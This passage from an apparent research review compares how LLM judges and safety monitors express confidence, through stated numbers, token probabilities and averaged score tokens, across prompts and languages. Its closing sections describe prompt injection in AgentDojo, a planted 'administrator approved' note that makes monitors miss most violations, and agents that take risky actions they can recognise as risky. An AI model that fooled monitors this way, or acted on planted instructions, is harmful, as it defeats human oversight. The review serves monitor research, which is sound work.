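Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar advantage on a task where the input doesn't determine the outcome. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, models guessed the age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although their guesses were about equally good. The reasoning models also rounded less. Multiples of five made up 61% of their numbers, compared with 91% for the chat models. But the prompt asked all 11 models to reason step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

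More reasoning doesn't necessarily make stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), the source of the confidence prompt that Chegini and colleagues used, found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) also found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when judging how sure experts are of scientific claims. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve.

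These studies are compatible with the results at 1% false alarms because Yoon, Michael and their colleagues tested stated confidence, while the large losses were in the token score. Reasoning also improved the stated score in *Reasoning's Razor*, raising average recall from 10.0% to 15.5%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared the two scores directly in reasoning models, and the stated score separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of seven cases. In models that don't reason, the token score was consistently better.

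Calibration and recall at 1% false alarms also measure different things. In the example with ties, scoring all 200 tied texts at 80 instead of 100 would make the model perfectly calibrated on them, but its recall at 1% false alarms would still be zero.

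## How the prompt and the language change which score looks better

A token's probability depends on the text before it. If one researcher reads the probability of "Paris" after a bare question about the capital of France, and another reads it after a prompt that also asks for a confidence score, they will get different scores for the same answer from the same model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested whether this difference can change whether token probability or stated confidence looks better.

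Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. With the confidence prompt from Tian and colleagues, each model wrote a short answer and then the probability that the answer was right. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, changed only the text in front of the answer, and recomputed the answer's token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60.

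### The same answer in three contexts

In the "bare" context, the user's message contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer. In another context, "Answer:" is at the start of the reply instead of in the user's message. In the last, the user's message is the full confidence prompt and the answer follows "Guess:" at the start of the reply, as it did when the model originally wrote it. The table also includes a follow-up test with a prompt that asks only for a short guess.

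| Text before the answer | Average token score | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message (bare) | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question in the message, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Full confidence prompt, "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated probability is the same in every row, so its AUROC is always 0.702. On average, it ranks answers better than the token score in the top two rows and worse in the bottom two. The score that ranked answers better changed between the bare context and the full confidence prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations. In 8 of those, the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero both times.

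Which score is better calibrated depends just as much on the prompt. In the bare context, the ECEs of the two scores differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the confidence prompt changed that difference by 0.287 and again reversed which score was better in 8 of 20 combinations. The token score's average ECE barely moved, from 0.309 to 0.308, but its errors changed direction. Token scores were too low on average in 18 combinations in the bare context and too high in all 20 after the confidence prompt. Which direction gives the smaller error depends on how often the model is right. Where accuracy was below 50%, the token score was never better calibrated after the confidence prompt than in the bare context.

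Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Without it, an assistant often begins its answer with something like "The capital of France is", which is probably why "Paris" gets a low probability as the first word, however sure the model is of the fact. Lin and colleagues raised this objection to scoring free text by its probability. Asking for a probability as well had almost no effect on ranking. It changed the token AUROC by only 0.002 when the reply included "Guess:".

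The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5 72B. Recalibration doesn't remove it. Kim and Kang fitted a correction curve to the token scores from one context and applied it to the same answers in the other. This raised the Brier score by 0.124 to 0.149 compared with a curve fitted in that second context. A developer who rewrites a prompt should therefore refit the temperature, even if the model and the cases stay the same.

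It makes the most sense to compute an answer's probability under the prompt that produced it. For answers the models gave under the short-guess instruction, the token score ranked them best when computed under that same instruction, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 in the bare context.

### One-letter answers and risk labels

Safety judges rarely answer in free text, so a test with lettered options is more relevant to them. Kim and Kang repeated the experiment on SciQ and MMLU with lettered options. One prompt asked for the letter alone, and the other asked for the letter and a probability. The score with the higher AUROC was the same under both prompts in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 between prompts for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5 9B, it changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148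 on MMLU.

This steadiness may be due more to the instruction than to the use of letter answers. Even the simpler of the two prompts told the model to reply with only one letter. In the free-text experiment, the AUROC gap also changed little between the short-guess instruction and the full confidence prompt, by 0.050 on average compared with 0.043 for letter answers. No change in which free-text score had the higher AUROC could be distinguished from noise.

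Like the letter format, a prompt that asks for "safe" or "unsafe" lists the permitted answers and asks for one of them, so the model can't spread its probability over different phrasings. When QwQ-32B judged unsafe text, dropping the request for a confidence number hardly affected the token score's recall with reasoning off but halved it with reasoning on. The two formats therefore seem alike only when the model gives its label immediately.

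Kim and Kang's experiment also has limits as evidence about a model that judges content "safe" or "unsafe". They kept each option's letter the same in both prompts, whereas in Hu's moderation experiment, swapping the letters sometimes turned false alarms into misses. The words "safe" and "unsafe" also have meanings of their own, and a moderation prompt usually includes a policy. Rewriting the policy changes what the label means, which is a bigger change than adding a request for a probability. Kim and Kang's exam questions each had one right answer, which the models found 65% to 96% of the time. When a case is uncertain, a preference for one label has more influence on the score.

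Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues measured such a preference in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated with models from 2025). In one test, they described a choice between options labeled with letters, stated that all were equally likely, and ended the prompt just before naming the outcome. With two options, "A" should get a probability of 0.5. The ten open models gave it between 0.72 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.99 (Gemma 3 27B).

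The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average, but with a preference this strong, averaging the scores and averaging the log-odds give very different results. A score of 0.99 where 0.5 is right means the letter adds about 4.6 to the log-odds. Suppose an action should get a risk score of 0.73, a log-odds of 1. With "unsafe" as option A, the log-odds are 5.6 and the score is 0.996. With "unsafe" as option B, they are −3.6 and the score is 0.027. The average of the two scores is 0.51, which loses most of the information about the action. The average of the two log-odds is 1, which converts back to the correct score of 0.73. Real preferences won't be exactly constant from case to case, but averaging log-odds is still the safer choice when the two orders disagree strongly.

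### Stating a likelihood and predicting an outcome

Mondal and colleagues' main finding is that a model can identify the right probability of an outcome and still predict a different outcome. In one example, the prompt gives the rates of burnout and anxiety among hospital staff. In surgical wards, where 18% of the staff work, 8% have burnout and 13% have anxiety. Elsewhere, 16% have burnout and 10% have anxiety. For an employee whose ward is unknown, the chance of burnout is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%, and the chance of anxiety is 10.5%.

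Mondal and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B choose the probability that an employee had anxiety from five options, and it assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. They then had it complete a sentence naming the employee's most likely condition, and it assigned a probability of 99.08% to "anxiety". The explanation it generated next calculated both conditions' rates correctly but still named anxiety as the more common one. Across many such cases, the models generally chose the right probability but rarely favored the most likely diagnosis. They made similar mistakes with dice after a hint such as "the result is greater than 3".

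The mistake is the choice of word, not the 99%, since a perfect model would also put nearly all its probability on one word in a sentence about the most likely condition. A prompt that asks for "safe" or "unsafe" also asks for the likelier answer, so a label's probability may not reflect base rates given in the prompt. This is a reason to ask for the probability of harm when the prompt contains statistics about it. The evidence for a written number is indirect because the models chose from a list, and both halves of the experiment used token probabilities and differed only in the question.

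### How stated confidence responds to a different answer

A monitor usually scores something that another model wrote. To imitate this, Kim and Kang placed a supplied answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. The dataset's correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of the pairs, both answers got the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. The models did give low confidence to answers that made no sense, with an average of 0.18 for a correct answer to an unrelated question.

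Part of the problem is that the questions were hard. At least one other model had got each of them wrong, and the models being tested answered only 24% correctly. A model that can't answer a question has little basis for rating the correct answer higher. But the wording of a correct answer affected stated confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and supplying the main form instead of the first listed alternative raised stated confidence by 0.114. With the alternative form, correct answers got slightly less confidence than wrong ones. Kim and Kang didn't report token scores for the same pairs, so the experiment can't show whether token scores would separate correct answers from wrong ones better.

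In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models factual questions under ten wordings of the instruction and measured how much each score varied when the answer kept its meaning. They also sampled ten answers per question and measured how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table gives averages for SciQ first, then for PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity.

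| Score | Variation across wordings | Response to a different answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.80 |

Stated confidence was the steadiest of the three scores, largely because it hardly responded to anything, and a model that always gave 90% would be perfectly steady. The "True" token score, the closest of the three to a risk label, responded far more to the content of the answer. Responding more isn't necessarily better, since random scores got 0.18 on the same measure in a simulation by Xia and colleagues, and two different wrong answers may warrant the same score. But the two token scores also had higher AUROCs, so at least some of their response tracked correctness.

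All ten instructions asked for a concise answer and nothing else. This probably explains why the answer's probability varied so little here, whereas it rose from 0.149 to 0.732 in Kim and Kang's experiment.

Two smaller checks also found stated confidence fairly steady. In *I-CALM* (2026), the calibration of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence hardly changed across four paraphrases of the prompt. In *Look It Up* (2025), the numbers that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under one wording correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with those they gave under another. But the correlation would be just as high if one wording raised every number by 0.2. The four prompts that Kuo and colleagues used to predict deaths in intensive care changed the level of the scores while barely affecting their ranking.

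### Languages other than English

Changing the language of the input can change which score looks better, even if the instructions stay in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters the same multiple-choice exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. The token score came from a prompt that asked for a letter, and the stated score came from a separate prompt that asked for a letter and a confidence percentage. The table gives the token score first and the stated score second, for questions on which both prompts produced a usable reply.

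| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.231 / 0.231 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| African languages | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.429 / 0.561 | 0.60 / 0.55 |

In English, the two scores were equally well calibrated, but in the African languages the stated score was clearly worse. Accuracy halved from English to the African languages. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, suggests that the average stated confidence fell only from about 0.94 to 0.93, while the average token score fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Both drops were much too small to match the drop in accuracy.

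The two prompts produced the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions, so some of the difference might come from the answers instead of the scores. When the answers matched, the stated score's ECE was still 0.105 higher. The result doesn't hold on AfriXNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The difference there was 0.009, and it reversed slightly when the answers matched.

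The token score ranked answers better in both languages, but its lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.05. Fitting Platt scaling separately for each language couldn't improve the ranking, but it cut the token score's ECE in the African languages to about 0.05 and the stated score's to 0.04. If a model used the token score to decide when to abstain, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its error rate in English.

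*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models, fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, on tasks that included content safety. Across 13 languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. Overconfidence grew most on safety judgments in Swahili, by 11.6 points. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate among accepted answers.

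Some commercial services now return option probabilities as an alternative to log-probabilities. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested such interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. OpenAI's model recognized a question about the time with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, only the English request would go through automatically. Among requests that a model understood in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often. Translating the requests into English first cut this difference to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

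Du and colleagues found too many wrong answers above the threshold, and Yao and colleagues found too many right ones below it. Both can happen at once when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Neither study tested stated confidence, so the evidence comparing the two scores outside English comes mainly from Grimbly's exam questions.

### What a fair comparison has to report

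Kim and Kang require the stated score, the token score and the grade to refer to the same answer. Some token scores break this rule by measuring the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own. In their experiment, this substitution usually made the token score look better at ranking, and it changed which score ranked better in 4 to 7 of the 20 combinations, depending on the context.

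They also measured how much other choices changed the gap between the scores. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for the bare context and the second is for the full confidence prompt.

| Choice | Change in the ECE gap | Change in the AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Exact or lenient grading | 0.181 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.027 |
| Average over all tokens or first token only | 0.054 / 0.060 | 0.070 / 0.026 |
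| Method of estimating calibration error | at most 0.027 / 0.010 | does not apply |

A paper should print the full prompt it used to get the token score, including any system message and the words that open the reply. Saying whether the prompt asked for confidence isn't enough, because which score looks better can differ between two prompts that don't ask for it. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies and found that 11 stated the context. By their reading, nine of the 15 methods took the probability-based score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six took it from one that did. Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from this difference.

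Papers should also report a ranking metric alongside the ECE, and an interval for the difference between the two scores on the same items. Separate intervals for each score are less useful, as the overlapping intervals in Hu's study showed.

Averaging over tokens matters less for risk labels, but other details matter instead: the label words and their order, the policy text, whether the model reasons first, and how much probability falls outside the labels. Interpreting the stated score requires knowing the scale, the number of tied scores, and the share of replies without a usable number. In Grimbly's study, counting unusable replies as wrong made the stated-confidence prompt look less accurate than the letter prompt in the African languages, while leaving them out made it look slightly more accurate.

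A comparison across languages should give the share of cases above the threshold in each language. The ECE alone isn't enough, since Yao and colleagues found no reliable difference in ECE between English and any other language for OpenAI's model. Authors should also say who translated the test items. Du and colleagues tested their models on the same items translated by people and by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. A judge may therefore look more reliable on a safety test that a language model has translated from English than it will be on messages that people write.

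## Averaging over the numbers a judge might write

A developer can also combine the written number with the token probabilities. When a model writes "7", it has usually also given some probability to 6, 8 and 9. Software that can read those probabilities can average over all the numbers the model might have written.

Suppose a judge rates the danger of a proposed action from 1 to 9, and gives a probability of 0.5 to 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the judge writes 7. The averaged score is

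averaged score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

where s runs over the allowed numbers. Here it is 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 7.7. On a scale with only two values, 0 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", the average is simply the token-probability score.

### What the likeliest number leaves out

Suppose the judge gives a second action a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 6 and 0.2 on 5. It writes 7 again, so the two written scores tie, but the second action's average is 6.3, which is lower than the first's. Averages rarely tie exactly, which matters at strict thresholds, where ties can reduce recall to zero.

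A small change in the prompt can also make the written number jump. If a judge gives a probability of 0.45 to 3, 0.44 to 8 and 0.11 to 5, it writes 3. If the change moves 0.02 from 3 to 8, the judge writes 8, while the average only rises from 5.4 to 5.5.

The average discards information too. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-point scale on which one judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 and another puts all of it on 2. Both average 2. If the scale measures danger, the average doesn't show that the first judge put half its probability on the most dangerous rating and the second put none there.

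G-Eval (2023), a method for rating generated text such as summaries with GPT-4, was an early and influential use of the average. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustJudge* that G-Eval doesn't divide by the total probability of the score tokens. If those tokens have a total probability of only 0.8, an average of 7.7 shrinks to about 6.2. This error is risky when rating danger, because a judge that puts half its probability on refusing to answer would halve the score.

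### How often the average does better

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average score with the most likely score on pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. They used four judges and three formats: rating each answer alone, rating both in one prompt, and choosing the better one. They tested each judge with and without a short written explanation before its verdict. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

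The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, when the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 9. A tie counts as half right. Each cell shows accuracy using the most likely score first and the average score second.

| Judge | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 87.4 | 84.0 / 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 / 72.7 | 72.2 / 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 / 63.8 | 62.7 / 72.1 |
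| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 / 64.6 | 66.0 / 75.2 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. When the models scored answers without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the average score picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, while a tie counts as 50%. That adds about 4 points for GPT-4o and 7 for Llama, which matches the table. On the other pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

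A finer scale of 1 to 99 didn't solve the problem for the written score when judges gave no explanation. GPT-4o's ties rose to 20% of the pairs and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed. Judges favor round numbers on this scale. On another dataset, with explanations, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036, and a number next to a multiple of five only 0.002. Without explanations, the finer scale didn't improve the average either. Its accuracy was 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. With explanations, the accuracy of Llama's average rose from 72.7% to 75.9% on the finer scale, while GPT-4o's stayed at 87.4%.

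Written explanations narrowed the distribution in every format tested. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers alone, the standard deviation of its scores was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. When nearly all the probability is on one number, the average is close to that number. Dropping the explanation raised the four judges' mean accuracy by 6.5 points with the averaged score, but by only 1.4 with the most likely score.

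When the smaller judges had to choose directly between two answers, however, they usually did much better with an explanation. The experiment also used only one prompt for each format. It tested ordinary assistants, so it is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

The spread of the distribution also carries a little information. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's scores tended to be more spread out on pairs that human raters disagreed about, but the rank correlation was only 0.24 when GPT-4o scored without an explanation. They also tried lowering each answer's average by its typical shortfall, the root-mean-square distance by which scores fall below the average. This changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. For a danger rating, one would instead raise the average by the typical excess above it, which would separate the two judges in the three-point example.

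### Contradictions between scores and comparisons

A judge can score answer A higher than answer B and then prefer B in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* measures how often this happens on about 10,800 pairs of answers. A pair counts as a contradiction if the higher-scored answer does not win the direct comparison, or if the scores are equal but one answer wins.

The *TrustJudge* method prompts the judge for a score on a 100-point scale, averages over the numbers the judge might write, and converts the average back to a 5-point scale. The table gives the percentage of contradictory pairs.

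| Judge | Written score | G-Eval-style average | *TrustJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 |

Simple averaging accounts for between 74% and 95% of the reduction, so the finer scale and the renormalization add little. The definition of a contradiction also favors averaging somewhat. Many pairs tie on a 5-point scale, and each tie counts against the written score when the direct comparison has a clear winner. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of those contradictions, although it would create new ones where the direct comparison was also a tie.

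A judge can be consistently wrong, so fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better scores. Wang, Song and colleagues also checked whether the *TrustJudge* score or the written score was closer to a human-verified reference score. On the 5-point scale, the *TrustJudge* score came closer between 45% and 57% of the time, depending on the judge, which is not far from even.

The choice of judge mattered more than averaging. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason contradicted itself on 58.8% of the pairs with written scores and on 49.3% with *TrustJudge*. Both rates are about twice those of the ordinary Llama model.

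The paper's text describes converting the probabilities to logits before applying the exponential function, which gives the ordinary average. Its formula, however, applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. A developer who implemented the formula as written would get 5.3 instead of 7.7 in the opening example, because each of the six numbers with zero probability would still get a substantial weight.

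### Which scale to use

*JudgeMoE* tests five scales (1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100) with small open models that rate summaries, conversations, explanations, answers and translations. In most runs, the averaged score agreed with human ratings better than the written score did. No scale was best overall, and each of the five came first in at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Labeled examples helped only modestly in choosing a scale and a way of reading the score. When Liu, James and colleagues used them to make that choice for each of 24 combinations, the average rank correlation with human ratings on new items was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always averaging on a 1–10 scale and 0.149 for always averaging on a 1–5 scale. Picking the best option with hindsight would have given 0.257, so the choice matters, but the best option is hard to identify in advance.

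The paper's main method trains a small network to combine the distributions of six judges, with each judge's weight varying by item. In a test that varied the network's inputs, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only the written scores, 0.310 with only the averages, 0.367 with both, and 0.378 with further summaries of the distributions, such as their entropy. The averages therefore keep more of the useful information than the written scores do, but it is better to store both where possible.

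### Correcting a taste for certain numbers

If a judge favors the number 5 regardless of the text it is judging, the average will shift toward 5. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures this preference by asking the model for a random number from the rating scale. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 8B favored the highest numbers, Gemma 2 9B favored both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 14B often favored 1.

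The correction adds this amount to the logit of each number before averaging:

λ × (ln(1 / number of possible scores) − ln P_random(s))

P_random(s) is the probability of s in the random-number test, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a judge scoring an answer assigns probability 0.6 to a score of 5 and 0.4 to a score of 4, for an average of 4.6. If its random-number probabilities are 0.4 for 5 and 0.1 for 4, the full correction (λ = 1) divides 0.6 by 0.4 and 0.4 by 0.1, which gives 1.5 and 4. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.27 for 5 and 0.73 for 4, and the average falls to 4.27. The full correction is contextual calibration with the request for a random number as the content-free input.

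Asato and colleagues tested five models and chose λ using labeled examples. The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. In the version shown, the rating instructions come before the request for a random number.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random-number correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
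| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |

Most of the large gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 7 to 47. The average for the other four models rose only from 75.5 to 77.6.

The correction barely helped on helpfulness, the task closest to judging chatbot answers. Four of the five models gave most answers a 3, although human raters most often gave a 4. The same models seldom chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Measuring a preference on a neutral prompt is useful only if the preference also appears in the real ratings, a condition that also limited contextual calibration for guard models.

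### When the number tokens are overconfident

Averaging is justified because the mean of an uncertain rating's true distribution is the guess with the lowest expected squared error. *JudgeMoE* proves the corresponding result for judges, provided that the judge's probabilities match the distribution of human ratings. Preference fine-tuning often makes token probabilities too extreme, which introduces error into the average.

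Suppose tuning multiplies the log-odds between any two numbers by five. An action with probability 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9 ends up with 0.92 on 7, and its average falls from 7.7 to 7.1. Another action, with 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 6, rises from an average of 7.2 to 7.8 and now ranks above the first. Making the probabilities more extreme can reorder items like this on a scale with more than two labels, but never with only two. A developer who fits a temperature to the number tokens should therefore recheck the ranking.

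Averaging also can't recover numbers to which the model assigns almost no probability. If a judge rarely gives any weight to scores below 5, its averages stay above 5, and fixing this requires training such as CalibSFT. Averaging doesn't calibrate a score either. When Liu, James and colleagues pooled six judges with equal weights and averaged the result, the ECE against human ratings was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network they trained on human ratings reduced it to 0.06.

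### Numbers that span several tokens

Some models have a single token for 85, while others write it as "8" and then "5". For the latter, the probability of 85 is P(8) × P(5 after 8), and software that reads only the first position can't distinguish 8 from 85, or 1 from 10 and 100. An exact average over two-digit numbers then needs the probabilities after every possible first digit, which can take ten further runs. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids both problems. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averages on that scale were at least as accurate as averages on a scale from 1 to 99 when the judges gave no explanation, but that the 1-to-99 scale was sometimes more accurate when they did.

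A short scale also fits within the limit of 20 log-probabilities per position. On the 99-point scale without explanations, the score tokens among GPT-4o's top 20 accounted for only about 0.88 of the probability on RewardBench. When a service returns no probabilities, a developer can average repeated replies instead. For the action with an average of 7.7, the average of 20 replies would typically be off by about 0.17 points.

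### Ratings of quality and ratings of danger

These studies mostly concern how good an answer is rather than how dangerous it is. The closest evidence on safety comes from 740 of the RewardBench pairs, with prompts drawn partly from XSTest and from Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. When the judges rated each of these answers on its own, without an explanation, averaging raised accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-4o, 2.6 for Llama, 3.2 for Prometheus and 3.9 for Mistral. On the reasoning pairs, it raised accuracy by 7.7 to 19.4 points. Across all formats, averaging raised accuracy in 16 of the 24 safety comparisons, lowered it in six, and made no difference in two.

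Even these pairs are an indirect test of a danger score. The judge was prompted to rate overall quality, with "ethicality" as one factor among several, and it only had to rank two answers to the same request. A monitor has to rank unrelated actions on one scale and catch the worst of them with few false alarms. Breaking ties should help a monitor too, but only if the judge's second and third choices of number track danger as closely as they track quality.

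## Rating the actions of tool-using agents

The harm an action does depends on the state of the world and on earlier steps. Deleting a backup folder is worse if it holds the only copy of its files. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be routine, but emailing the file to a stranger is a leak. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of what runtime monitors can guarantee, gives the example of an assistant with a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. A judge that sees only the next transfer can't tell whether it breaks the limit, but ordinary software can enforce the limit exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. A rule against emailing personal information still needs a judge to decide what counts as personal.

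Whether an action can be undone affects the cost of a mistake, and so how sure the software should be before it lets the action run. Suppose a correct action is worth 1 point, doing nothing is worth 0, and a wrong action costs λ points. If the action is correct with probability p, running it is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Moving the folder to a recycle bin might have a λ of 1/9, so a 10% chance of being correct is enough. Deleting it permanently might have a λ of 100, which requires a chance of just over 99%. If the judge's scores are whole percentages, only 100% is high enough.

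### Judges that read tool calls

Ray tested whether judges notice who asked for an action. The test used tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, bank transfers, bookings and chat, and where attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. Ray took the final tool call from each of 123 tasks and showed it to a judge twice, once with the request coming from the user and once with the same words coming from a tool's output. A judge that ignored the source would do no better than chance.

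The smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, rated both versions equally risky in all 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorized version higher in 15 pairs and rated the two versions equally in the other 108. A 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorized version higher in 116 pairs. The labels follow from a rule that only the user can authorize an action, so the test covers one kind of context, not danger in general.

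The many ties arise partly because Ray's judge scores are verbalized. Ray prompts the judge for a whole number from 0 to 100, and the software takes the first such number in the reply, counting an unreadable reply or a refusal as 0.5. The 3-billion-parameter judge's token probabilities might have separated some of the tied pairs, but Ray used only the written numbers. Ray also used only the "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 3, which could have supplied a token-probability score.

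On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote and labeled, the AUROC rose from 0.53 for the judge with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.998 for the one with 32 billion. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. A harder test used 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, presented as instructions without tool calls or history. The AUROCs of 23 judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and 10% of the user requests.

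Ray also set thresholds meant to guarantee that at most a chosen share of violations gets through. The method scores a sample of known violations and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. The sample was half of the AgentDojo violations, fewer than the 19 needed for a limit of 5%, so at that limit the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a limit of 10%, the threshold had to equal the lowest score of any violation in the sample. Google's Gemma 2 9B then missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

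Such a guarantee also fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the action, Gemma's miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 23% to 80%. With the note, eight of the 11 judges in this test missed clearly more violations.

### What models know, notice and do

A model that can recognize a dangerous action may still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on situations from ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools' output. Agents completed 934 runs, and a second language model picked out the risky ones. After removing duplicates and filtering by hand, the researchers turned the remaining 328 runs into three tests.

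| Test | What the model receives | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | over 98% |
| Identification | The full record of the run | 60% to 88% |
| Execution | The record up to the risky action, to continue as the agent | 5% to 26% |

A model passes the first two tests by answering that the action is risky. The descriptions in the knowledge test make this easy. One, about a nearly full disk, gives away the mistake by stating that the agent "deleted the files without verifying their importance". A model given the full record has to identify the missing check without this hint. Both tests also contain only risky runs, so a model that called everything risky would pass every time.

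The execution test is stricter. A language model scored the agent's next actions from 0 to 3 for the likelihood and severity of harm, and only a 3, the safest score, counted as a pass. An agent that took a slightly risky step therefore failed, as did one that wiped a disk. Throughout, the target is a label that a language model gave to simulated runs, with some human filtering.

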